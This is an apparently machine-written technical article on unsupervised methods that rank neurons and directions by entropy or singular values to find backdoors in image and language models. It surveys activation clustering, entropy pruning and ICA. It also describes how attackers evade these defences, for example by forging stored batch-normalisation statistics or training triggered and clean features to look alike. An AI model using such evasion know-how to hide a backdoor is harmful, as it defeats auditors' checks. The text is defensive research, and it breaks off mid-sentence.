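# Unsupervised methods for finding anomalous components in neural network activations

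## What is ranked and what "anomalous" means

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Unsupervised methods for finding anomalous components collect activations over a large set of inputs, compute a statistic for each part of the network, and rank the parts by how unusual their statistics are. The statistic is usually an entropy or a singular value. A person or another program can then examine the top-ranked parts. The methods are called unsupervised because they don't need labelled examples of what is wrong.

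Such methods appeal most to people who must vet a model that somebody else trained. The model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and ordinary tests will not reveal it. A ranking narrows the search from thousands of parts to a few dozen, but much of the difficulty lies in determining whether the top-ranked parts are the ones worth worrying about.

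### Neurons, directions and the activation matrix

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations; in an image network it is one channel. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and every layer reads from it. Some layers, called MLP layers, contain their own neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

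An activation matrix has one row per input (or per token) and one column per neuron. The table below is an invented example with six inputs and three neurons.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Projection on (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −3 | 40 | −1.4 |
| b | −3 | 1 | 40 | −1.4 |
| c | 0 | −2 | 40 | −1.4 |
| d | −2 | 0 | 40 | −1.4 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 40 | 2.8 |
| f | 2 | 2 | 40 | 2.8 |

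The last column belongs to a direction, which is a unit vector in the layer's activation space. Projecting an input onto a direction means multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of the vector and adding the products. This gives one number per input, as a neuron does. Below, a component is any part of a network that can be scored on its own, here a neuron or a direction.

Directions matter because single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neurons as "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of content. A common explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations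 of activations. If that is right, a feature may lie along a direction that doesn't match any single column of the matrix.

### The statistics

The covariance of two neurons is the product of their deviations from their own means, averaged over inputs. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. In the table, neurons 1 and 2 each have a variance of 3.7, and their covariance is 0.3. Neuron 3 never varies, so its variance is 0.

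Singular value decomposition writes a matrix X as USVᵀ, where the columns of V are orthogonal directions (the singular vectors) and the diagonal of S holds their strengths (the singular values). If the mean of each column is subtracted first, the leading singular vector is the direction of greatest variance. That variance equals the square of the singular value divided by the number of rows. For the table, the leading vector is the direction in the last column, with singular value 4.9 and variance 4.0. The second vector has singular value 4.5 and variance 3.3. Without the subtraction, neuron 3 ranks first with a singular value of 98, although it does not help distinguish one input from another.

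Discrete entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures in bits how hard it is to guess which of a finite number of states something is in, where pᵢ is the share of inputs in state i. If a neuron counts as "on" when its value is positive, neuron 1 is on for three of the six inputs and has an entropy of 1 bit, while neuron 3 is always on and has an entropy of 0. Differential entropy, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, is the counterpart for continuous values with density p. It can be negative. It also grows when all the values are doubled, so a fair comparison between neurons requires first scaling each to mean 0 and variance 1.

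The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a ranking matches known labels. It is the probability that a random anomalous item scores above a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If e and f are the anomalous inputs, ranking by distance from the mean places them (2.8) below a and b (3.2) and above c and d (2.0). They score higher in half of their comparisons with normal inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5. Ranking by the size of the projection in the last column gives an AUROC of 1.

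### Scoring inputs and scoring components

One can score the table's rows to find odd inputs, or its columns or combinations of columns to find odd neurons or directions. Both tasks use the same covariances and singular vectors, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) score rows in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They point out that an outlier may have a typical length and typical distances to its neighbours, while a group of outliers can still shift the mean in a shared direction. If the shift is large enough, the group also increases the variance along that direction. This suggests a simple method, which they describe before improving on it: find the direction v of greatest variance and score each data point by the size of its projection on v, measured from the mean.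 This method recovers e and f in the table, where distance from the mean failed.

Scoring the inputs also produces v, a direction in the network's activation space. Someone interested in components can discard the row scores and keep v as a candidate for inspection, looking first at e and f to work out what it represents. But v may not be the direction that reveals the anomaly. If input a were changed to (2, −4) and input b to (−4, 2), with the other inputs unchanged, the greatest variance would lie along the difference between neurons 1 and 2. That direction reflects ordinary variation among normal inputs, and e and f project to zero on it.

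Ranking components can also help find anomalous inputs. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) ranks the channels of a vision-language model by their variance on normal images and uses the top ones to detect abnormal images, on the grounds that channels with almost no variance on normal data mostly hold dormant concepts or background noise. An earlier defence by Liu and colleagues (2018) instead pruned the neurons that stay dormant on clean data, on the suspicion that they might contain a backdoor. These choices are compatible because the first method selects channels that are useful for detection and the second selects neurons that are suspect, so a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing its purpose.

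The distinction also limits what we can conclude from published scores. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when certain names appear in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when other names appear, then used activations to detect the second kind of prompt. Their AUROC figures measure how well the detectors separate the two kinds of prompt. A high AUROC is good evidence that the difference is present somewhere in the activations, but it doesn't show which neuron or direction carries that difference.

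### Three meanings of "anomalous"

A component may be anomalous because its statistics are unusual, because a different process produced it, or because it causes behaviour that nobody wanted.

A score directly measures only one of these, unusual statistics. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a low threshold. Applied to components, this definition makes a neuron anomalous if its entropy, variance or largest value would be improbable among the other neurons of its layer.

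Dong and colleagues define an outlier by its origin instead, as a data point "generated according to a different process than the majority of the data". Ruff and colleagues give the example of a collection of cat pictures, where a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from another distribution, while a cat of a rare breed is an improbable draw from the right one. They then drop the distinction because the detection methods are the same for both. For components, the analogue of origin is training history. Poisoned data or a separate round of fine-tuning may have shaped one direction while ordinary training shaped the rest, and an auditor would want to tell them apart.

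Unwanted behaviour can arise without a second process. Johnston and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which leading language models pick up from fine-tuning on desired behaviour. Any components that support it came from the same training as the components that make the model useful, so there is no particular reason to expect their statistics to stand out.

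A component can be a statistical outlier and still be a normal part of the model. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,000, while the median is about 0.2, so almost any statistic of size would rank those two coordinates at the top. Yet these values arise in ordinary pretraining, and the model depends on them. Setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five standard tests from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they were set to their averages instead, because they work as constants, like the fixed term b in y = Wx + b.

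That finding does not hold for every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Zeroing the massive values raised perplexity from 5.0 to 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4. They found no clear indicator that distinguishes the models that break from those that barely change. Later work still describes massive activations as near-constant values that act as implicit parameters, according to the summary in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they also reduce the diversity of representations and constrain attention in later layers. So how extreme a component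 is does not establish whether it matters or whether the model would be better off without it.

Conversely, a harmful component can appear harmless. Some neurons become permanently inactive during training, and *RangeAD* (2026) uses these "dead" neurons as the starting point for a detector of unusual inputs. If a data set contains no backdoor triggers, a backdoor neuron that activates only when its trigger appears will look the same as a dead neuron. Both will have a column of zeros, so no statistic of those activations can distinguish them.

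### Missing labels and the first backdoor defences

Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the 19th century. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) therefore gives too late a date when it credits the first definition of an outlier to Douglas Hawkins in 1980. Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation so different from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Labels have been scarce throughout this history because anomalies are rare, and anomalies vary so much that a few known examples seldom represent the next one.

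Labels are even scarcer for network components than for data such as bank transactions, where the bank can check for fraud by calling the customer. Someone can label a direction as anomalous only if they already understand what it does, and Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers still lack a satisfying formal definition of the features they are looking for. Backdoors add a further difficulty, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

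*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) describes a backdoor attack on a road-sign classifier. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. The paper's defence, activation clustering, was an early attempt to find such poisoned examples without trusted data. It is based on the idea that the network gives a genuine speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons, and that its activations should reflect this.

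The method groups the last hidden layer's activations for all training examples by class. It reduces each class's activations to about ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which Chen and colleagues found more effective than principal component analysis, and splits them into two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering on raw pixels. On road signs and film reviews, the clusters separated the two perfectly.

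Splitting a class in two always yields two clusters, even if the class is clean, so a further test is needed to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. The test Chen and colleagues judged best retrains the network without the suspect cluster and checks how the new network classifies the removed examples. The new network classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs. Tests that need less computation gave somewhat overlapping scores for clean and poisoned classes. On a measure of how well two clusters fit the data, clean classes scored as high as 0.11, while one poisoned class scored only 0.09.

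These results are strong, but the setting was favourable because the networks were small and poisoned examples made up a sizeable share of the data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) objects that clustering needs a non-trivial fraction of anomalous examples, which real monitoring rarely offers. Someone who receives a finished model without its training data may have no triggered inputs. Scoring the components themselves then becomes attractive, though the silent neuron described above suggests that activations alone may reveal little in that case.

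### The common procedure

Methods that rank components differ mainly in the score, and share the steps around it.

1. Collect activations on a set of inputs. The choice of rows can change the verdict. At the position where LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation occurs, its value averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so over those positions alone the column is nearly constant. Over all tokens the same column shows ordinary values and rare, enormous spikes.
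2. Choose the unit. Within an MLP layer single neurons are a natural choice. In the residual stream Elhage and colleagues argue that the coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it, without changing what the model does. That favours directions, although the massive activations, which stay in the same few coordinates on every input, show that trained models do not treat all coordinates alike.
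3. Compute a score for each unit. One family of methods uses the entropy of a neuron's values, originally to decide which neurons to prune. Another uses singular values and takes the leading singular vectors as the candidates. The backdoor defence known as spectral signatures also computes a leading singular vector, but uses it to score training examples, which are rows.
4. Rank the units. One must decide which end of the list is the suspicious one, and a very low entropy may deserve as much attention as a very high one.
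5. Inspect the top of the list. Usually this means reading the inputs that activate a component most strongly, forming a guess about its role, and then changing the component to see whether the output changes as the guess predicts.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of networks into decomposition, description and validation. A ranking gives the order in which to describe the parts, but it does not validate the descriptions. Without an independent list of anomalous components to compare against, it is easy to mistake a plausible story about the top few entries for a successful detection.

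## Scoring single neurons by the entropy of their activations

The simplest way to rank components is to estimate the entropy of each neuron's activations over many inputs and inspect the neurons with the lowest entropy first. The method assumes that an ordinary neuron's activations roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, while a neuron that responds to a backdoor trigger has a second, smaller peak for inputs that contain the trigger. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so the second peak should lower the neuron's entropy.

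### Computing the score

The values to collect are pre-activations, the numbers that reach a neuron before the network applies its nonlinear function. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, turns every negative number into 0, so if half of a neuron's pre-activations are negative, half of its outputs are exactly 0. A distribution with half its mass on a single point has no density, so the formula for differential entropy does not apply. Software will still return a number, but each halving of the histogram bin width lowers it by another 0.35 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Many language models use the GELU instead, which avoids the pile-up at exactly 0 but squeezes all negative inputs into the range from −0.17 to 0.

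The next step is to subtract the neuron's mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation. The entropy of the result is the standardised entropy. Dead neurons need separate treatment because their standard deviation is 0, which makes the division impossible.

The density p is unknown, so the entropy has to be estimated from the recorded activations. The histogram estimator sorts the values into bins of width Δ and computes −Σ p̂ⱼ ln(p̂ⱼ/Δ), where p̂ⱼ is the share of inputs in bin j. Wide bins smooth out the density's shape, which makes the estimate too high. For a Gaussian, the error is about Δ²/24, or 0.04 nats for bins one standard deviation wide. Narrow bins hold few inputs each, and random differences in their counts look like real structure, which makes the estimate too low. With 1,000 inputs and bins 0.05 wide, the estimate for a Gaussian neuron is about 0.07 nats too low.

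The nearest-neighbour estimator does without bins. One measures the distance εᵢ from each value to its k-th nearest neighbour and computes

ψ(n) − ψ(k) + ln 2 + (1/n) Σ ln εᵢ,

where n is the number of inputs and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. Short distances mean crowded values and therefore low entropy. With k = 1 and 1,000 inputs, chance alone moves the estimate by a few hundredths of a nat. A larger k steadies it but blurs fine detail. Repeated values are a nuisance, since the logarithm of a zero distance is minus infinity, and they are common in models that store activations in 16-bit formats. One such format, bfloat16, has only 128 distinct values from 1 up to 2.

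These errors affect the ranking of neurons less than the entropy estimates themselves, as long as every neuron has the same number of inputs and the same bin width. But many histogram routines divide the range between each neuron's minimum and maximum into a fixed number of bins, so a single extreme value widens all of that neuron's bins and changes its place in the ranking.

### Why a Gaussian has the highest entropy

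Let g be the Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 1, and let p be any density with the same mean and variance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/g(x)) dx, measures how far p is from g. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Since ln g(x) = −½ ln 2π − x²/2, the average of ln g depends only on the mean and variance, so it is the same under p as under g. The divergence therefore simplifies to h(g) − h(p), where h is the differential entropy. So no p has a higher entropy than g, and the lower the entropy of p, the further p is from Gaussian.

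The maximum, h(g), is ½ ln(2πe), or about 1.42 nats. A uniform distribution with variance 1 has 1.24 nats, and a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian, has 1.35. A mixture of two Gaussians with different means is not Gaussian, so its entropy at variance 1 is also below 1.42 nats.

### How the score depends on the share of triggered inputs

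Suppose a neuron's values follow a standard Gaussian on ordinary inputs, and a trigger present in a share ρ of the inputs shifts them upwards by 6 standard deviations. The two groups barely overlap, so the entropy of the mixture is close to 1.42 plus the entropy of the group labels, −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ). The variance of the mixture is 1 + 36ρ(1 − ρ), and standardising the values subtracts half the logarithm of this variance from the entropy. At a 10% share, the result is 1.419 + 0.325 − 0.722, or about 1.02 nats.

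| Share of inputs with the trigger | Variance before scaling | Standardised entropy | Shortfall | Distance of triggered inputs from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.24 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 2.6 standard deviations |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 5.1 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 1.04 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 5.9 standard deviations |

The entropy shortfall shrinks almost to zero as the trigger becomes rare, even though the triggered inputs lie further from the mean in relative terms. This happens because entropy averages over all inputs, so a tiny group contributes little. Other measures of non-Gaussianity, which can also score directions, give more weight to extreme values.

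Whether a shortfall of 0.10 makes the neuron stand out depends on how much the scores of ordinary neurons vary. The neuron is five standard deviations below the rest if their standard deviation is 0.02, but only two below if it is 0.05, in which case many ordinary neurons score about as low. A shortfall of 0.01 is smaller than the errors of either estimator at 1,000 inputs. If triggered inputs make up 0.1% of the source, a random sample of 1,000 inputs also has a 37% chance of containing none.

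### Pruning backdoored image networks

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of the idea on backdoors. Zheng and colleagues considered a defender who trains a network on a set of images that may include poisoned ones. The defender scores every neuron by standardised entropy over the same images, then prunes those with unusually low scores by setting their weights to zero. Each neuron in an image network produces a grid of values per image, so they kept only the largest value.

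The theory assumes that each neuron's values follow a mixture of two Gaussians, one for clean images and one for poisoned images. Their means are almost the same in ordinary neurons and far apart in backdoor neurons. Under that assumption, some threshold must separate the two kinds of neuron perfectly. This guarantee is limited because it assumes that ordinary neurons are close to Gaussian, and taking the largest value makes them less so. The maximum of many independent Gaussian values tends towards a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, whose standardised entropy is 1.33 nats. That is 0.09 below the Gaussian's entropy even without a trigger, about the same shortfall as a 1% share produces in the example above.

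In practice the threshold is relative, which removes much of this problem. Zheng and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of the entropies within each layer and prune every neuron more than u standard deviations below the mean. They set u to 3 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and to 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A skew shared by all neurons in a layer also lowers the mean, so it cancels out.

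The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Attack success is the percentage of triggered test images that the network assigns to the class the attacker wanted, and accuracy is the percentage of clean test images that it classifies correctly.

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
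|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class (small pattern pasted on the image) | 100.00 | 0.86 | 93.86 | 93.88 |
| BadNets, every class shifted by one | 93.89 | 0.61 | 94.60 | 94.49 |
| Clean-label (poisoned images keep plausible labels) | 98.83 | 0.91 | 94.99 | 94.42 |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 99.67 | 2.80 | 94.11 | 93.79 |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 99.62 | 2.24 | 94.17 | 93.67 |
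| Refool (an artificial reflection) | 98.40 | 8.90 | 94.24 | 93.35 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 97.91 | 0.94 | 93.87 | 93.17 |

These reductions are large, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Entropy pruning is least effective against Refool, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, where it brought the success rates of six attacks below 1% but only reduced Refool's from 80.61% to 17.07%. Another method, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial changes in their weights, reduced it to 0.21%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that under Refool the clean and poisoned values have closer means and variances, which makes them harder to tell apart.

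Attack success after pruning is only indirect evidence about a ranking, since a defender can disable a backdoor by pruning the right neurons along with many wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore defined a neuron's sensitivity to the backdoor as how much the loss on triggered images falls when that neuron alone is pruned. They could compute this independent label because they had planted the trigger themselves. In the layers they plotted, the most sensitive neurons had unusually low entropy, but so did some neurons with little or no sensitivity. They also relaxed the pruning threshold step by step until attack success dropped below 10%. This required pruning two neurons for BadNets with one target class and for Blended, but 43 for WaNet and 79 for Refool.

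The entropies on those plots run from about 4.6 to 5.5. The differential entropy of standardised activations cannot exceed 1.42 nats, or 2.05 bits, so the plotted values must be on another scale. They would be consistent with a histogram entropy that omits the bin width. Such a score can still rank neurons, but the choice of bins affects the ranking as well as the values.

Results were mixed at lower poisoning rates. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, entropy pruning still reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.91%, which suggests that its trigger shifts some neurons' activations a long way or that ordinary neurons differ little. Refool still succeeded 24% of the time at that rate, and the clean-label attack 16% of the time at a 5% rate. An attacker who knows about the defence can also train the network to give clean and triggered images similar internal features. After pruning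 against one such attack, the network still assigned a quarter of the triggered images to the attacker's class.

In *BackdoorBench*, a larger comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the performance of entropy pruning varied considerably from attack to attack, and that the choice of threshold very strongly affected both attack success and accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had listed robustness to this choice among the method's advantages, because values of u around 3 worked for most attacks on CIFAR-10. Both findings can be true. The threshold is easy to set when a defender already knows that 3 works, but with a new kind of network there are no triggered images on which to find the right value.

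### The variant for clean data only

Entropy pruning needs data that includes triggered inputs, though they need not be labelled, and someone who downloads a finished model may have none. Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement for networks that use batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and variance. During training, the network keeps running averages of each neuron's mean and variance. If the training data contained poisoned images, these averages describe the mixture of clean and poisoned values, and they are stored in the model, so they can be used without the data.

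The defender runs clean images through the network, computes each neuron's mean μ and variance σ², and compares them with the stored mean μ̃ and variance σ̃². Treating both distributions as Gaussian, the KL divergence between them is

ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½.

Here, a large value makes a neuron suspect, and the defender prunes neurons whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean.

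For the neuron in the worked example, the divergence is 0.38 at a 10% share, 0.02 at 1% and 0.0003 at 0.1%. The divergence falls even faster than the entropy shortfall. With 500 clean images, sampling error alone produces divergences of about 0.002, so a trigger at a 0.1% share would again go undetected.

On the same CIFAR-10 networks, this variant reduced attack success to between 0.64% and 7.03%, with the highest figure for the clean-label attack. Zheng and colleagues write that both of their methods reduce attack success below 1%, but their results do not support this. Against Refool on Tiny-ImageNet, the variant left attack success at 23.79%, slightly worse than entropy pruning. It took 0.39 seconds on 500 images, compared with 10.69 seconds for entropy pruning, and ten clean images were enough to remove the BadNets, clean-label and Blended backdoors.

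The stored averages are also easy to forge. An attacker can replace them with the values for clean data and adjust the scale and offset that follow, which leaves every output unchanged and reduces the divergence to zero. Most language models have no stored averages to compare, because they use layer normalisation or a variant of it, which computes the mean and variance from each token's vector and keeps no record of the training data.

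### What else a low score can mean

In the worked example, the 1% of inputs that shift the neuron could be pictures of dogs instead of pictures with a trigger, and the distribution and its entropy would be the same. Networks have many neurons that are useful because they respond to one kind of content, and such neurons should have low standardised entropy. They can easily outrank a backdoor neuron. If a neuron splits the inputs evenly into two groups 6 standard deviations apart, as a neuron that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes might, its shortfall is about 0.46 nats, compared with 0.10 for a trigger in 1% of inputs. Even a neuron with uniformly distributed values, which form no separate groups, has a shortfall of 0.18.

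Research on multilingual language models offers many examples of useful neurons with low entropy, because researchers in that field look for them. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a score called language activation probability entropy. For each neuron, it takes the share of tokens in each language on which the activation is above zero, rescales these shares to sum to 1, and computes their discrete entropy. With four languages, a neuron that is active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the others scores 0.40 nats, while one that is equally active in all four scores 1.39. The method selects the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons. It requires the language of every text, so it is not unsupervised in the sense used here, and it measures entropy across languages instead of the entropy of the neuron's values. But the neurons it selects are specialists and show no sign of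 a fault.

Neurons that are rarely active can still be important. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) found that neurons with low entropy scores are seldom active but tend to have large outputs. Pruning them because they look odd could damage the model in one language without changing its test results in another.

Neurons that do almost nothing can get the lowest entropy scores. If the activations aren't standardised and the discrete entropy is computed from a histogram with fixed bins, all of a dead neuron's activations fall into the same bin and its entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. Dead neurons then fill the top of the list. The language score has the same problem, since a neuron that was active on a single token, in a single language, also scores 0. *Language-Specific Neurons* therefore excludes neurons with negligible activity. *Language Arithmetics* (2025)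 applies a stricter filter and drops any neuron whose activity in every language stays below the 95th percentile of all activity. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses the score for its original purpose.

For pruning, however, low entropy marks a neuron as dispensable rather than dangerous, so an entropy of 0 can be useful to find. *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023) counts a ReLU neuron as on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise, and uses the entropy of this state to guide pruning. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, and one that is always on never uses its nonlinearity, so a simpler network could do the work of a layer made up of such neurons.

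An auditor can't simply discard the dead neurons either. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early defence, prunes the neurons least active on clean inputs until accuracy on those inputs starts to fall. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, attack success dropped sharply once enough neurons had been removed. But dormancy doesn't reliably indicate a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which combined this pruning with further training, the clean-label attack still succeeded 99.36% of the time and the Blended attack 90.92%.

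Even with a known trigger, the label "backdoor neuron" is less clear-cut than the theory requires. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed individual channels from backdoored networks and measured the effect on clean and triggered images separately. They sorted the channels into backdoor, clean, redundant and hybrid, where hybrid channels mattered for both kinds of image. A ranking that puts a hybrid near the top is partly right, but pruning that channel will somewhat reduce accuracy on clean images.

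### Entropy and language models

Later work on language models seems to have kept the observation behind entropy pruning more than the score. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a backdoored BERT, an early transformer for classifying text, and found that the trigger shifted the values of some neurons and left others almost unchanged, as in image networks. The method fits a Gaussian to each neuron's values on clean text, then counts how many neurons stay within three standard deviations of their mean on each new text. A low count marks the text as suspicious. The AUROC averaged 0.96 over four data sets and four kinds of trigger, compared with 0.86 for the best other detector tested. The lowest single result was 0.85, for triggers made of a sentence structure instead of particular words.

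This is good evidence that triggers change the activation distributions of single neurons in at least some language models, but it does not show that those neurons can be found without seeing the trigger. Yi and colleagues point out that a defender who does not know the trigger cannot locate the relevant neurons precisely, so they average over all neurons. Clean text also provides a fixed standard, so a single triggered input can stand out by its distance from the mean, even though it barely changes the entropy of a mixed data set. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) returns to pruning neurons, but it starts by comparing internal states on prompts with and without trigger words, which assumes that such prompts are available.

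Other researchers measure the entropy of attention, which a transformer uses to gather information from other tokens, instead of the entropy of neuron activations. For each token, attention assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens it draws on, and their discrete entropy is low when the weights concentrate on a few of them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the average attention entropy of clean and backdoored language models and found it much the same, even in models whose attackers had deliberately manipulated attention. *EntropyScan* (2026) reports a more useful signal in models that process both images and text. It takes only the attention that goes to the image, rescales those weights to add up to 1, and computes a variant called Tsallis entropy separately for each layer. Averaging over a whole model may hide a difference that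 appears only in particular layers and on particular tokens. Both methods score whole models or layers, so they don't rank neurons for inspection.

"Entropy neurons" are neurons in the last layer of a language model that regulate how uncertain the model's output is. The name refers to the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, not of the neuron's own activations. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies these neurons from their weights. They have unusually large output weights, yet little direct effect on the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens.

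This happens because the matrix that converts the residual stream into those scores has some singular values close to 0, about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 Small. Anything a neuron writes along the corresponding directions has almost no direct effect on the scores, but it makes the vector longer. The final layer normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores together. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers that to 73%, although the first token is still the more likely. To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons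 in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

Entropy neurons are unusual components, and their large weights would stand out in a ranking by weight size. But the way they work doesn't require their own activations to have low standardised entropy, so there is no reason to expect them at the top of the ranking described here.

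## Searching for directions whose activations are least Gaussian

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss a feature that many neurons share. Suppose a trigger appears in 1% of inputs and shifts each of 100 independent neurons by 0.6 standard deviations. The standardised entropy of each neuron falls by less than a millionth of a nat, which is far too little to measure. Along the direction that weights all 100 neurons equally, the shifts add up to 60 but the independent noise adds up to only 10, so the trigger moves the projection by 6 standard deviations. The standardised entropy along this direction falls by 0.10 nats, the same as for the single neuron in the earlier example.

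Trying directions at random won't find the least Gaussian ones, because activations along most directions look Gaussian. Projecting onto a random direction adds up many coordinates with small weights, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) describes a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that doesn't require independent coordinates. It implies that most one-dimensional projections of a large, high-dimensional data set are close to Gaussian if the data vectors have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal. A Gaussian projection therefore tells us little, and *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) concludes that the projections special to a given data set are the ones far from Gaussian. Statisticians call the search for them projection pursuit.

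### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard method for this search. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In general, the data are x = As, where s contains independent sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. A mixture of sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources are, so the least Gaussian directions should correspond to single sources.

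The method has three steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from the activation matrix.
2. Whiten the data, which means rescaling them to have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. If the covariance matrix is EDEᵀ, where E holds its eigenvectors and D the variances along them, this means multiplying each centred vector by ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ.
3. Rotate the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. Any rotation preserves the result of step 2, so this is the only freedom left.

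After whitening, no direction can rank highly just because its activations are large. The method then rotates the axes to lower the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies. Rotation doesn't change their joint entropy, so lowering this sum also lowers their mutual information, which is the sum minus the joint entropy and is 0 only if the coordinates are independent. The least Gaussian axes are therefore also the most independent ones.

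ICA assumes one independent source per dimension, and activations in a language model probably don't fit that assumption. If the superposition hypothesis is right, there are more features than dimensions, but ICA returns at most one component per dimension. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that ICA still returns projection pursuit directions when its assumptions fail. These directions are unusual but need not be separate causes of the data.

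A search over many directions can also find unusual ones by chance. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) shows that some projections of pure Gaussian noise are clearly non-Gaussian when the number of data points is comparable to the number of dimensions, but that all of them are close to Gaussian when the points far outnumber the dimensions. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) applies ICA to the language model Llama 3 70B and reports that each run gives a slightly different result. It also reports that some components contain only noise if the data have fewer sources than the components requested.

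### Negentropy, log cosh and kurtosis

Negentropy is another name for the entropy shortfall, h(g) − h(y), where g is a Gaussian with the same variance as y. Computing it requires estimating the density of y for every candidate direction, so in practice ICA uses proxies that are faster to compute.

FastICA, the most common algorithm, usually relies on the function log cosh, which behaves like y²/2 near zero and like |y| far from it. For values with mean 0 and variance 1, the proxy is proportional to

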